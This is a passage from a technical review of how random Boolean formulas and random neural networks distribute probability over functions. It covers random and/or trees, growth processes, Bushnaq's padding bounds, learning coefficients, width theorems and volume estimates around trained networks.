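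Upper bounds come from deleting parts of a tree that cannot affect its output. If an AND gate has the leaf x as one input, its other branch matters only when x is 1. If an OR gate further down that branch also has x as an input, the OR gate's other branch matters only when x is 0. These conditions contradict each other, so deleting the OR gate's other branch doesn't change the function. Chauvin and colleagues proved that an infinitely large random tree almost always shrinks to a finite one in this way. A tree for f must keep at least as many gates as the smallest tree for f has, and the probability of keeping that many falls exponentially with their number. This gives an upper bound proportional to exp(−cL/k²), where c is a constant.

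The bounds are easy to misquote because papers in this field measure size differently. Chauvin and colleagues count gates, while Lefmann and Savický, Gardy and Woods, and most later authors count leaves. A tree always has one more leaf than it has gates, so an exponent of L + 1 in leaves is L + 2 in gates. Chauvin and colleagues count gates but print Lefmann and Savický's lower bound as ¼ × (1/(8k))^L. This cannot be right, because it would make the probability of x with one variable at least 1/4, and they calculate 0.211. The version in Gardy and Woods, which uses leaves and an exponent of L + 1, does not have this problem. From here on, L is the number of leaves in the smallest tree.

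Both bounds are loose. For XOR with two variables, the true probability is more than a thousand times the lower bound. For the parity of sixteen bits, which has a formula with 256 leaves, the lower bound is about 3 × 10^−542. The constant c in the proof is below 1/16, so the upper bound is at least about 0.94 and excludes almost nothing. *And/Or trees* (Broutin and Mailler, 2015) tightened the upper bound with a symmetry argument. If f depends on only e of the k variables, each other set of e variables gives a different function with the same probability, so the bound can be divided by the number of such sets. This helps for functions of a few variables among many, but not for the parity of all of them. Berchenko later built a learning theorem on bounds of this kind.

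### More input variables

The results so far fix the number of variables, k, and let the formula grow. Kozik (2008), in *Subcritical pattern languages for and/or trees*, studied how the limiting probability of a function changes as k also grows. The function stays fixed and depends on only a few variables, such as the AND of the first two, so it ignores the added ones. Kozik proved that its limiting probability shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^(L+1), where L is the number of leaves in the smallest formula for the function. When k is large, doubling it divides the probability of a particular two-variable AND by about 8, that of a particular XOR by about 32, and that of a particular three-bit parity, whose smallest formula has ten leaves, by about 2,048. True and False have L = 0 by convention, so their probabilities roughly halve.

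The padding argument suggests where the exponent comes from. Each of the L leaves in the smallest tree must be the right literal out of 2k, which contributes L factors of 1/k. The rest of the formula must not change the result, and the most likely way to satisfy that is a single coincidence between literals, which contributes one more factor of 1/k. The coincidence can be "x OR NOT x" in the padding, or a repeated literal, since x AND (x OR anything) is just x. Genitrini, Gittenberger and colleagues (2013), in *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions*, confirmed that when k is large, nearly all the trees for a function are smallest trees with a single expansion of this sort.

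Adding inputs therefore raises c, the number of bits that the mechanism requires in the earlier toy model, but adding gates does not. With k inputs, each leaf of the mechanism has to be one particular literal out of 2k, which takes log2(2k) bits. That is about 2.6 bits per leaf with three inputs and about 11 with a thousand. Adding gates doesn't change c because the mechanism still needs the same few leaves and one neutral partner for them.

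Genitrini and Mailler (2015), in *Generalised and Quotient Models for Random And/Or Trees and Application to Satisfiability*, found the same law when the size of the formula and the number of variables k grow together, so the law does not depend on letting the formula become infinitely large before adding variables. However fast k grows with the size of the formula, the probability of a fixed function is asymptotically a positive constant times (1/k)^(L+1). The probability of False therefore goes to zero like 1/k, so a large random formula with many variables is almost certainly satisfiable, meaning that at least one input makes it output 1.

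Genitrini, Gittenberger and colleagues showed that the law still holds, and only the constants change, if one treats "a AND b" and "b AND a" as the same formula or lets a gate take more than two inputs. *The fraction of large random trees representing a given Boolean function* (Fournier, Gardy and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar link between probability and complexity for formulas built from implication alone.

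The result can depend on how one measures size, though. In *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues let gates have any number of inputs and counted gates and leaves together. The probability of a non-constant function then falls as (1/k)^L, where L is the number of gates and leaves in its smallest tree. For XOR this gives an exponent of 7 instead of 5. True and False no longer become rare, and each keeps a probability of about 16% however many variables there are. This is because a typical large tree in this model has about √k leaves attached directly to the root, so a variable and its negation quite often both appear there, which makes the whole formula constant.

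### Ignoring the names of the variables

Part of the decline comes from requiring particular inputs. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, and someone looking for "an AND of two inputs" may not care which pair it is. Genitrini and Mailler therefore also studied a model that ignores variable names. Two formulas count as the same if consistently renaming variables, or swapping a variable with its negation throughout, turns one into the other. The model gives equal probability to each resulting class of formulas with n leaves and at most k different variables.

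In this model, the probability of a type of function falls as (1/k)^(R+1), where R is the number of leaves in the smallest formula minus the number of different variables in it. R therefore counts how many times the formula reuses a variable. AND uses each of its two variables once, so R is 0 and the probability falls only as 1/k, compared with 1/k³ for one particular AND. XOR has four leaves and two variables, which gives 1/k³, compared with 1/k⁵ for one particular XOR. Three-bit parity has ten leaves and three variables, so its probability falls as 1/k⁸ even when any three variables will do. Most of parity's rarity in large families therefore comes from having to reuse the same inputs, rather than from picking out the right three.

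This decline stops once k exceeds about n/ln n, which is roughly 145 for a formula with a thousand leaves. Above that threshold, the probability behaves as (ln n/n)^(R+1), whatever the value of k. Genitrini and Mailler wrote that they had no intuition for the threshold. A likely reason for it is that a formula without variable names is partly a grouping of its leaves, with one group for each variable. If all groupings of n objects are about equally probable, the typical number of groups is close to n/ln n for large n, so a limit above that number seldom excludes anything. But when there is no cap on k, formulas in this model tend to use more variables as they grow, so size alone does make every type of function rarer.

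### Balanced trees

The and/or trees so far could have any shape, and most large ones are lopsided. Broutin and Mailler showed that the distribution of functions depends heavily on the shape of the trees. For a wide range of random shapes, a large tree seen from the root looks like one long path with small, finite branches hanging off it. The part of the tree within a finite distance of the root then determines the function, and Kozik's law holds. If the leaf nearest to the root gets ever further away as the tree grows, the probabilities of True and False each tend to one half, and the probability of every other function tends to zero.

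The simplest example is a balanced tree, in which all leaves are at the same depth. If p is the probability that the tree outputs 1 on one input and 0 on a different input, adding a level changes p to p − p². With one variable, p is the probability that the tree computes x. It starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/4 and 3/16. After a hundred levels it is about 0.9%, and it keeps falling roughly as 1 divided by the depth. In trees of unrestricted shape, with the same gates and literals, it settles at 21% instead, because the output can depend directly on a leaf near the root, however large the rest of the tree is.

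Allowing negated leaves also affects the limiting distribution. In *Balanced And/Or trees and linear threshold functions*, Fournier, Gardy and Genitrini studied balanced trees of AND and OR gates without negated leaves. If the two gate types are equally probable, the limiting distribution for k inputs is uniform over k functions: "at least one input is 1", "at least two inputs are 1", and so on up to "all k inputs are 1". With three variables, majority ("at least two") therefore has a probability of 1/3, compared with 0.00015 in the earlier table. If AND is even slightly more probable than OR, the AND of all the inputs has a limiting probability of 1.

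### Growing the right function

A balanced tree can also use one kind of gate throughout. Brodsky and Pippenger (2003), in *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, call this a growth process. It starts with a function chosen at random from a set of simple ones, such as the inputs. Each step then feeds independent random formulas from the previous step into the same kind of gate.

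Leslie Valiant used such a process in 1984 to show that the majority function has short formulas. In his process, the probability concentrates on majority until almost every random formula computes it. A simple example is a gate that outputs the majority of its three inputs. If each input is independently 1 with probability p, the output is 1 with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is above p when p is between one half and 1, and below p when p is between 0 and one half.

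Suppose three of five variables are 1. A randomly chosen variable is then 1 with probability 0.6. One level of gates raises this probability to 0.648, two levels to 0.716, four to 0.899 and seven to 0.99998. When only two variables are 1, the probability falls towards 0 in the same way. Even after adding up the risk of error on all 32 possible inputs, a random formula with seven levels computes five-bit majority exactly with a probability above 99.9%. Enlarging the formula therefore raises the probability of one specified function, out of more than four billion, from zero to nearly one.

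Savický proved in 1990 that a growth process approaches equal probability for all functions of its variables under three conditions, which Brodsky and Pippenger set out. The gate must output 1 for exactly half of its possible inputs, it must not be a parity function or the negation of one, and the starting set must contain all the variables, their negations and both constants. The three-input majority gate meets the first two conditions, so adding negations and constants to the leaves of the five-variable formulas meets the third and lowers the limiting probability of majority from 1 to 1/4,294,967,296.

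Brodsky and Pippenger classify the possible outcomes more generally. Formulas built from XOR gates end up uniformly distributed over some set of parities and their negations, or in a few cases alternate between two such sets. A gate is monotone if changing one of its inputs from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. Suppose the gate is monotone and the leaves include no negations. If the gate outputs 1 for more or fewer than half of its possible inputs, the probability concentrates on a single threshold function, with a cut-off that depends on the gate. If it outputs 1 for exactly half of them and the number of variables is odd, the result is majority. If the number of variables is even, ties are possible, and the probability spreads over functions that agree with majority except on some or all of the ties.

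The majority construction needs a number of levels proportional to the logarithm of the number of variables. But Brodsky and Pippenger can guarantee a close approximation to Savický's uniform limit only at a depth that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so equal probability may hold only for formulas far too large to build.

For three variables, the limits under the various rules are as follows.

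| Construction rule | Leaves | Parity of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND/OR trees of any shape | Inputs and negations | 0.000000081 | 0.00015 |
| Balanced AND/OR trees | Inputs and negations | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced AND/OR trees | Inputs only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Balanced trees of majority gates | Inputs only | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced trees of majority gates | Inputs, negations, constants | 1/256 | 1/256 |
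| Balanced trees of XOR gates | Inputs, negations, constants | 1/16 | 0 |

Every row describes formulas that grow without limit, and none of the rules explicitly favours a particular function. Whether growth makes the right function rare, common or certain depends on the gates, the leaves and the shape of the tree. Simplicity bias appears in the first row but not in the fifth, where parity is exactly as common as True.

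### Circuits that reuse results

All these theorems are about formulas, which must recompute an intermediate result each time they use it. This repetition makes the formulas for functions like parity large, as the XOR construction for sixteen bits showed. Since the exponent in Kozik's law is based on formula size, every repetition lowers the probability of such a function. Nobody seems to have proved a similar law for circuits, with the size of the smallest circuit in the exponent, though it would be natural to expect one. Broutin and Mailler mention circuits with sharing only as another model to consider.

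In Mozeika, Li and Saad's infinitely wide layered circuits, the independent draws follow exactly the rule of a growth process. The limits for balanced trees therefore also hold for these circuits if width goes to infinity before depth.

Circuits with a fixed width and growing depth can behave quite differently from trees. Suppose each layer consists of three-input majority gates that may read the same gate more than once. Each layer then has a nonzero chance that all its gates read only a single gate in the layer below. In a deep enough circuit this almost certainly happens somewhere, and from that layer on every gate computes the same function. That function depends on chance events in the earlier layers, so the probability that it is majority doesn't approach 1 with depth as it does in a tree.

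## How much of weight space a mechanism occupies

A large and/or tree can stay correct because nearly all of its leaves make no difference to the output. Computer programs are a simpler example. Suppose a machine reads its program from left to right, and the shortest program for some task has K bits. If the machine stops reading after those K bits, any later bits have no effect, like the spare bits in the earlier toy model. So at least a fraction 2^−K of all programs of length T do the task, however large T is.

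In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to extend this padding argument to neural networks. The argument gives only a lower bound on the share of programs that do a task, because quite different programs may do the same task. That share is at least 2^(-K), however long the programs get.

The argument resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Solomonoff induction usually builds that preference into the prior. Here every program has the same length and the same probability, but a simple mechanism gets more total probability because it leaves more bits free, so more programs implement it. In both cases, a learner that starts from the prior and updates on the data has a total prediction error at most K bits greater than that of the true process.

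But Solomonoff induction covers programs of every length and running time, so it can't be computed. With a fixed length T, any task that needs more than T bits has a prior fraction of zero, as does a function in a family of circuits too small to compute it. Bushnaq also limits time and memory, and the guarantee then compares the learner with the best program within those limits. The guaranteed share also depends on the choice of machine. If translating programs for a second machine takes 300 bits, the guaranteed share for a 100-bit program falls from 2^−100 to 2^−400 there. This drop is enormous, but it doesn't depend on T either.

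### The same cost for a network

Weights are real numbers, so the settings that reproduce a function exactly may have no volume at all. Bushnaq therefore allows a tolerance. Let each of D weights vary uniformly over an interval of length L, which gives a total volume of L^D. Choose a reference setting w*, and collect all the settings whose predicted log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε, for every possible input and label. The cost of w* in bits is then

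C = log2(total volume / volume of the matching settings).

C expresses the prior fraction on a logarithmic scale, since the matching settings make up 2^−C of the space. For the AND gate, which fills 1/48 of the space of threshold units, C is about 5.6 bits. Matching settings can lie anywhere in the space and use any mechanism, so C describes a function rather than any particular mechanism.

Bushnaq's bound applies to a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting a weight, adjusts that weight according to how well the setting predicted each label, and outputs the weighted average of the settings' predictions. Over N examples, the learner's expected total error in bits is at most C + Nε plus the total error of w*.

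1. Multiply together the probabilities that the learner gave to the labels, one after another. The product equals the average, over the whole prior, of the probability that a setting gives to the full sequence of labels.
2. The matching settings make up 2^−C of the prior. Leaving out all the others can only lower the average.
3. A matching setting gives each label at least 2^−ε times the probability that w* gives it, which comes to at least 2^−Nε times for the full sequence.
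4. The learner therefore gives the sequence at least 2^−(C + Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. Taking logarithms turns this into the bound.

With C = 100, ε = 0.001 and 10,000 examples, the learner loses at most 110 bits more than w*, or about 0.011 bits per label. The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so it still works if a classifier is trained on outdoor photographs of animals and tested on indoor ones, as long as w* predicts well on both. This requires the tolerance to hold for every possible input, which shrinks the volume of matching settings and raises C.

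The bound holds for any architecture, so we can't use it to work out how C changes with size. In the earlier toy cases, C stays fixed if the added parts are inert and rises by 14.5 bits per thousand added parts if each has a 1% chance of disrupting the mechanism. In the toy case of a randomly wired circuit of width w, C includes log2(w) bits for each result the mechanism reuses.

Networks would have a fixed penalty if, like the machine, they could run a short program stored in a few weights and ignore the rest. Bushnaq conjectures something close to this, that a Bayesian network learner would predict as well as any program within certain limits of time and memory, with a penalty of the program's length plus a one-off amount for building the machine out of weights.

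Bushnaq expects the conjecture to be false for arbitrary architectures. A "network" here is any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a random polynomial probably behaves nothing like a random program. Recurrent networks can simulate a bounded machine, and so can transformers (the architecture behind most language models) when they write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough for the conjecture to hold, but then found the proof for transformers harder than expected and left open whether the architecture needs some further property. Bushnaq is more confident in the converse, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

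Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't settle how network size affects the prior, because the one-off overhead is specific to one architecture, and a wider network is a different architecture. Someone would still have to show that the overhead of building the machine is no larger in a wide network than in a narrow one. Networks without recurrence may also need a different measure of complexity, and Bushnaq's earlier post *Proof idea* suggests one closer to circuit size than to program length. For example, a short program can compute the parity of any number of bits by looping over them, but a circuit needs extra gates for each additional bit.

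### How the volume shrinks with the tolerance

Singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, is a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Around a setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, where the loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, V(c) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c higher. For small c, V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ, so each halving of c adds about λ bits to the information needed to locate that region.

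We can work out two cases by hand, both with two weights between 0 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below c fill a quarter circle of area πc/4, so λ is 1. If the loss is (ab)², either weight can take any value as long as the other is close to zero. The area is then √c × (1 + ½ ln(1/c)), so λ is ½, with a logarithmic correction. Lowering c from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only about 7. A spare hidden unit is like the second case, because it barely affects the loss if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are near zero.

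Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that λ equals n/2 for a network with n weights if the loss curves upward in every direction. The value of λ is lower if the loss stays flat in some directions.

The learning coefficient λ, though, measures how fast the volume shrinks as the loss tolerance approaches zero, not the prior fraction itself. If the loss is the share of wrong outputs, the AND gate still fills 1/48 of its weight space at zero tolerance, so its λ is 0 even though a fraction of 1/48 corresponds to 5.6 bits. Width also affects λ and the prior fraction differently. Three-bit parity has only eight outputs to get right, and at a correct setting from which small weight changes can move all eight independently, λ for the squared error is 4, however many weights the network has. The volume could still shrink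 with width at any rate.

A commenter under *Proof idea* doubts that λ has any automatic connection with program length. For a countable set of hypotheses, the learner's total excess error is at most log(1/p), where p is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Program length affects this bound only if someone chooses a prior that reflects it. For continuous weights, the total excess error keeps growing, roughly as λ log2(n) bits after n examples. With λ = 4, that is about 40 bits after a thousand examples and 80 after a million, so the prior's fixed contribution eventually matters less than λ.

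The padding argument answers this objection only for programs, where a uniform prior over a fixed length favours short programs without anyone having chosen it to. The commenter mentions one known link between code length and λ, from Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021). If one embeds the codes of a Turing machine in a continuous space of noisy codes, unused bits become flat directions, and the length of the code limits how large λ can be. For ordinary networks, the objection stands until someone proves a version of Bushnaq's conjecture.

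### Wide networks and small circuits

For fully connected networks, a theorem describes how the fraction of weight space that a mechanism occupies changes with width. The change depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose each of N hidden units contributes an independent number from the standard normal distribution. Under standard scaling, the output is the sum divided by √N, and it exceeds 1 with a probability of 16% at every width. Under mean-field scaling, the output is the sum divided by N, and the probability is 0.08% for ten units, 8 × 10^−24 for a hundred and about 10^−219 for a thousand.

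Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the mean-field scaling. Their networks take d inputs, each +1 or −1, and have a fixed number of layers, N units in each hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. Each unit's output is a bounded, non-polynomial function of its total input, and this function doesn't change too steeply. The target assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the 2^d possible input combinations, and the loss is the mean squared error over all of them.

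The reduced entropy s of a target is the limit of −(1/N) × ln(P) as the width N grows, where P is the prior probability that the loss is at most ε. (Strictly, it is the upper limit, in case the values don't settle.) P therefore falls roughly as e^(−sN), so −log₂(P) is about 1.44 × s × N bits. Under this prior, the number of bits grows in proportion to the width, far faster than the logarithm of the width.

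The main theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each number of inputs d, at a fixed depth. "Polynomial" here means at most some fixed power of d, where the power depends only on the depth. The following statements are equivalent:

- the reduced entropy of the targets is polynomial;
- networks of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, compute the targets with an error that tends to zero;
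- at some polynomial width, a Bayesian learner with polynomially many random examples reaches an expected error that tends to zero;
- the infinitely wide Bayesian learner also does so with polynomially many examples.

So each unit reduces a mechanism's share of weight space by a moderate factor if and only if a small network can compute the target. Parity is one such target, because the counting method needs only one hidden unit per bit. Steep bounded units can replace the method's threshold units.

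Half of the proof is a construction that Vaintrob and Hänni call cloning. It starts with a network that has W units per layer and computes the target. It then divides each layer of a much wider network into W groups, so that every unit in a group approximates the same unit of the small network. Each unit in the wide network has N incoming weights, but the units in each group below have nearly equal outputs, so only the average weight from each group matters. If W is 10, two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, but only 10,000 averages need particular values. The weights can otherwise stay random. At most about W + d + 1 quantities per unit need particular values, however wide the network is, so the cost is N times an amount that depends on W and d. The harder half of the proof goes in the other direction. Vaintrob and Hänni start with a wide network that has a low cost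 per unit, select polynomially many of its units, and show that a network built from them has nearly the same output on every input.

The pessimists are therefore right about the prior fraction under mean-field scaling, since it falls exponentially with width even for the simplest targets. But it falls much faster for complicated ones. If two functions have reduced entropies of 2 and 3, the first is about 22,000 times as probable with ten units and about 3 × 10^43 times as probable with a hundred. A prior can therefore favour small circuits more strongly as width grows, even though all circuits become rarer. The theorem ties reduced entropy to network size only up to a polynomial, so it doesn't rank two functions with circuits of similar size.

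Bushnaq's bound would be of little use here, because as N grows, a penalty proportional to N eventually outweighs any fixed amount of data. Vaintrob and Hänni's learner avoids this problem by also multiplying the training loss by N. The evidence then grows in weight as fast as the penalty, and only the penalty per unit affects how many examples the learner needs.

The exponential fall also depends on requiring outputs of a certain size. Under mean-field scaling, the outputs of a random network shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√N, which makes even the function that always outputs 1 exponentially rare. Dividing by N instead of √N doesn't change an output's sign, so if we read only the sign, each Boolean function has the same prior fraction under both scalings. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the results of sampling experiments that read a Boolean output from the sign.

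Under the standard scaling, the outputs of a random network stay about the same size as the network widens, but learning is no longer biased toward small circuits. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers stay as they were drawn from the prior, and learning reduces to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. As Vaintrob and Hänni note, such methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, even though small networks can compute them. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes*, Hänni compares this kind of learning to fitting a polynomial, but warns that the calculations behind the comparison were only loosely worked out.

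*A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a post announcing slides from a talk by Hänni on this work, limits the result to Bayesian learning with certain scalings of the prior. In the comments, a reader asked whether this meant networks could learn the XOR of 1,000 bits. The answer was that they could with Bayesian learning, but not with gradient descent, the method engineers use.

Depth is another limitation. In *generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob writes that the bounds could be practical for two or three layers but are only of theoretical interest for deep networks, because the exponents grow with the number of layers. For a similar reason, Vaintrob and Hänni don't present "learnable if and only if a small circuit computes it" as a theorem. Their constructions keep the size polynomial but don't preserve depth, which distinguishes many classes of circuits.

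### Volumes around trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which its predictions stay nearly the same. They measured the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical, and normally set the limit at 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The region includes only points that a straight line from the trained weights can reach without crossing the limit.

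Scherlis and Belrose estimate the region's volume by choosing random directions and searching along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. Some weights have no effect on the test data, and the region can extend infinitely far in those directions, so they mostly replace plain volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution used for initialisation.

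The exponent n makes the average very hard to estimate. Take a region shaped like an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. Nearly every random direction combines long and short axes, and the short ones limit how far the region extends in that direction. A typical direction gives r ≈ 0.14, while a ball of the same volume would have a radius of 0.32. Raising both to the thousandth power makes the typical estimate about 350 orders of magnitude too small. Extremely rare directions account for the difference, and no realistic sample includes them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using running averages of squared gradients, which Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores.

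For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. The estimate uses divergence measured on 20 text sequences totaling 10,926 tokens.

They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding poor performance on a set of held-out images, so that it fitted its training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, both with and without the correction for flat directions. It had the larger volume for much of training, but the order changed at around 30,000 steps, when its loss on the held-out "poison" images also diverged strongly from its loss on ordinary test images.

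When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on the divergence, the volume changed roughly as the limit to the power n/2. That exponent corresponds to the largest possible learning coefficient, which means there are hardly any flat directions. For Pythia, halving the limit would reduce the log volume by about 15 million bits. Studies that measure the learning coefficient from the training loss find values below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from using KL divergence, which is a stricter criterion, or from the Gaussian prior, which limits how much volume flat directions can contribute.

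These estimates are best read as lower bounds. The method is right on average and never gives a negative volume, so it can overestimate the volume a thousandfold in at most one run in a thousand. There is no similar limit on underestimates, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. A lower bound can show that a network's behaviour has at least a certain probability, but not that the behaviour is improbable. Underestimation may also weaken the comparison between the poisoned and the normal network, because the two estimates could be too low by different amounts.

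The region around one trained network also leaves out settings elsewhere that behave the same way. Some of these are copies with the hidden units in a different order. A layer of 10,000 units has about 10^35,659 orderings, which is negligible next to 10^360,000,000. Settings that produce the same behaviour by another mechanism could add far more, and the method can't count them.

The networks in these experiments differ in task and architecture as well as size, so we can't tell from the estimates how the number of bits needed to specify a mechanism changes as a network grows. Measuring that would require volumes for the same behaviour at several widths. If the number stayed near 39 bits per weight, the prior fraction would fall exponentially with the number of weights. The number of bits per weight would fall if most of the added weights could vary without changing the behaviour.

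## What random networks compute as width and depth grow

When a task has only a few input bits, a computer can measure prior fractions directly instead of estimating volumes. It draws every weight of a network at random, runs the network on all possible inputs and records the outputs as a string of bits. With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, so each draw gives a 128-bit string that identifies the function. The share of draws that give the same string estimates that function's prior fraction.

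### Counting repeated functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weight settings for a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. The parameter-function map is the rule that takes each weight setting to the function the network computes. The network has 2,001 weights, and the samples ranged from ten million to ten billion settings. Some functions appeared many times. If all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 functions of seven bits were equally probable, even ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats.

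The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. This is an example of Zipf's law. Under this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^−10.

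The common functions were simple, as measured by how well their output strings compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this from a general bound, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b), where K is the complexity of the function and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The bound only limits how common a complex function can be, so a simple function can still be very rare. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats the match between such priors and a popular compression algorithm as interesting, but argues that every learning method, including neural networks, relies on restrictive assumptions.

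Valle Pérez and colleagues also argued that once a network can express every function, P(f) should change little as it gains more weights. The fit to Zipf's law is weak evidence for this, because the law fixes the list of probabilities but not which function has which probability. A particular function could drop from tenth most probable to ten-millionth without changing the curve. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found Zipf's law in fully connected networks, image networks and transformers, but the order of the functions differed between architectures.

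In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved part of the bias exactly for the simplest network, a single threshold unit with no bias term whose weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the unit has two inputs and weights of size 2 and 1. The four choices of signs make it output 1 on three, two, one or none of the four input patterns. In general, the 2^n choices of signs for n weights give 2^n different counts, so every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n. Only one function outputs 1 on no input patterns, so for seven bits, "always 0" has a prior fraction of 1/128. A count near the middle has the same total probability, but many more functions share it.

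This result is about how balanced a function's outputs are, which is only one aspect of its complexity. Parity outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, and so does the function that copies the first input. In a sample of threshold units, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most common functions with balanced outputs were those that copy a single input.

### A network made of ANDs and an OR

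In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) designed a network whose prior is easier to calculate. Each weight into a hidden unit is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. These weights determine the unit's bias so that the unit outputs 1 exactly when every input with weight 1 is on and every input with weight −1 is off. Each hidden unit is therefore an AND of some inputs and negated inputs. The output unit takes the OR of the hidden units, and a coin flip determines whether to negate the result.

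An OR of ANDs is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). XOR is (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y), which contains four literals. Ignoring the order of the hidden units, each weight setting corresponds to exactly one DNF formula, so the number of literals in a function's shortest DNF is a natural measure of its complexity for this network. Mingard drew 10^8 weight settings for four inputs. These produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest DNF.

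The parity of four bits was one of the missing functions. Its shortest DNF has eight ANDs of four literals each, the maximum for four bits. With eight hidden units, each unit has to supply a different one of these ANDs. Each unit has 3^4 = 81 possible settings, and the ANDs can be assigned to the units in 8! ways, so the prior fraction is 8!/81^8, or about 2.2 × 10^−11. That is 700,000 times lower than if all functions were equally probable. Whether parity counts as simple depends on the measure, because its DNF is long but its output string compresses well. Each added input bit appends a flipped copy of the string so far (01, 0110, 01101001).

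The same calculation shows that parity's prior fraction falls as the network gets wider. To compute parity with sixteen hidden units, a network needs all eight of parity's ANDs, and every other unit must either repeat one of them or have only zero weights, in which case the output ignores it. The prior fraction is then about 1.1 × 10^−16. In much wider networks, each added unit multiplies the fraction by about 1/9, since nine of the 81 settings are harmless. This is the earlier toy model, in which each part carries a fixed risk of disruption. An extra AND can switch the output on for more inputs, and no other unit can switch it off. At a width of 40, the two constant functions together have more than 99.5% of the probability. Mingard points out that standard networks on Boolean data do not depend on width this strongly.

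### Why the prior settles down in wide networks

In a standard network, the weights into the output unit have both signs, so hidden units can cancel each other's effects. With one hidden layer of N units, the output for any input is the sum of N independent random contributions, divided by √N under standard scaling. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a normal distribution as N grows, and the variance of that normal distribution does not depend on N.

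The outputs for two different inputs also become jointly normal. Their correlation depends on how similarly a random hidden unit responds to the two inputs, not on the number of units. The outputs for all 2^n inputs become jointly normal in the same way, and the same argument applies to each further layer. A random function is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

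A Boolean function is a pattern of positive and negative outputs, so its prior fraction approaches the probability of that pattern under the limiting normal distribution. For two inputs with correlation c, the outputs have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. If c is 0.5, this probability is 2/3, so 00 and 11 have probability 1/3 each, while 01 and 10 have 1/6 each. Widening the network further hardly changes these numbers, just as the prior fraction levels off for large and/or trees. With all 2^n inputs, every function's prior fraction has a positive limit unless one output is an exact weighted sum of the others, which doesn't happen with a layer of ReLU units and random biases.

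The limit can approximate networks of moderate width well. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Gaussian processes closely matched the probability that a random finite network produces a given set of labels. But the central limit theorem's relative error is largest for extremely improbable events, so the prior fraction of a rare function such as parity may be close to its limit only in much wider networks.

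The limit is also fairly insensitive to the distribution of the weights. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves convergence for smooth activations such as tanh when the first layer's weights are Gaussian and the later layers' weights have a mean of zero, the right variance and a finite third moment. The first layer differs because a unit with seven inputs adds up only seven terms, so the distribution of the sum still depends on the shape of the weight distribution. This may be why the probabilities for a single threshold unit differ between Gaussian and uniform weights.

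We can learn about functions from the Gaussian limit, but very little about layered mechanisms. In a very wide network, nearly every random draw of the weights gives the hidden layers the same correlations between inputs, whatever function the network computes. The functions differ only in how the last layer combines a huge number of random units, so we have no reason to expect the hidden layers of a network that computes parity to represent the XORs of pairs of bits in any special way.

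A mechanism that uses a few particular units becomes rarer as the network widens. In the counting method for three-bit parity, three hidden units determine the answer. In a wide network with N hidden units, three particular units can determine the answer only if their output weights are very large or the contributions of the other N − 3 units nearly cancel on every input. Both conditions become less probable as N grows, so the fraction of parameter settings in which those three units carry out the counting method goes to zero, while the fraction that computes parity approaches a positive limit.

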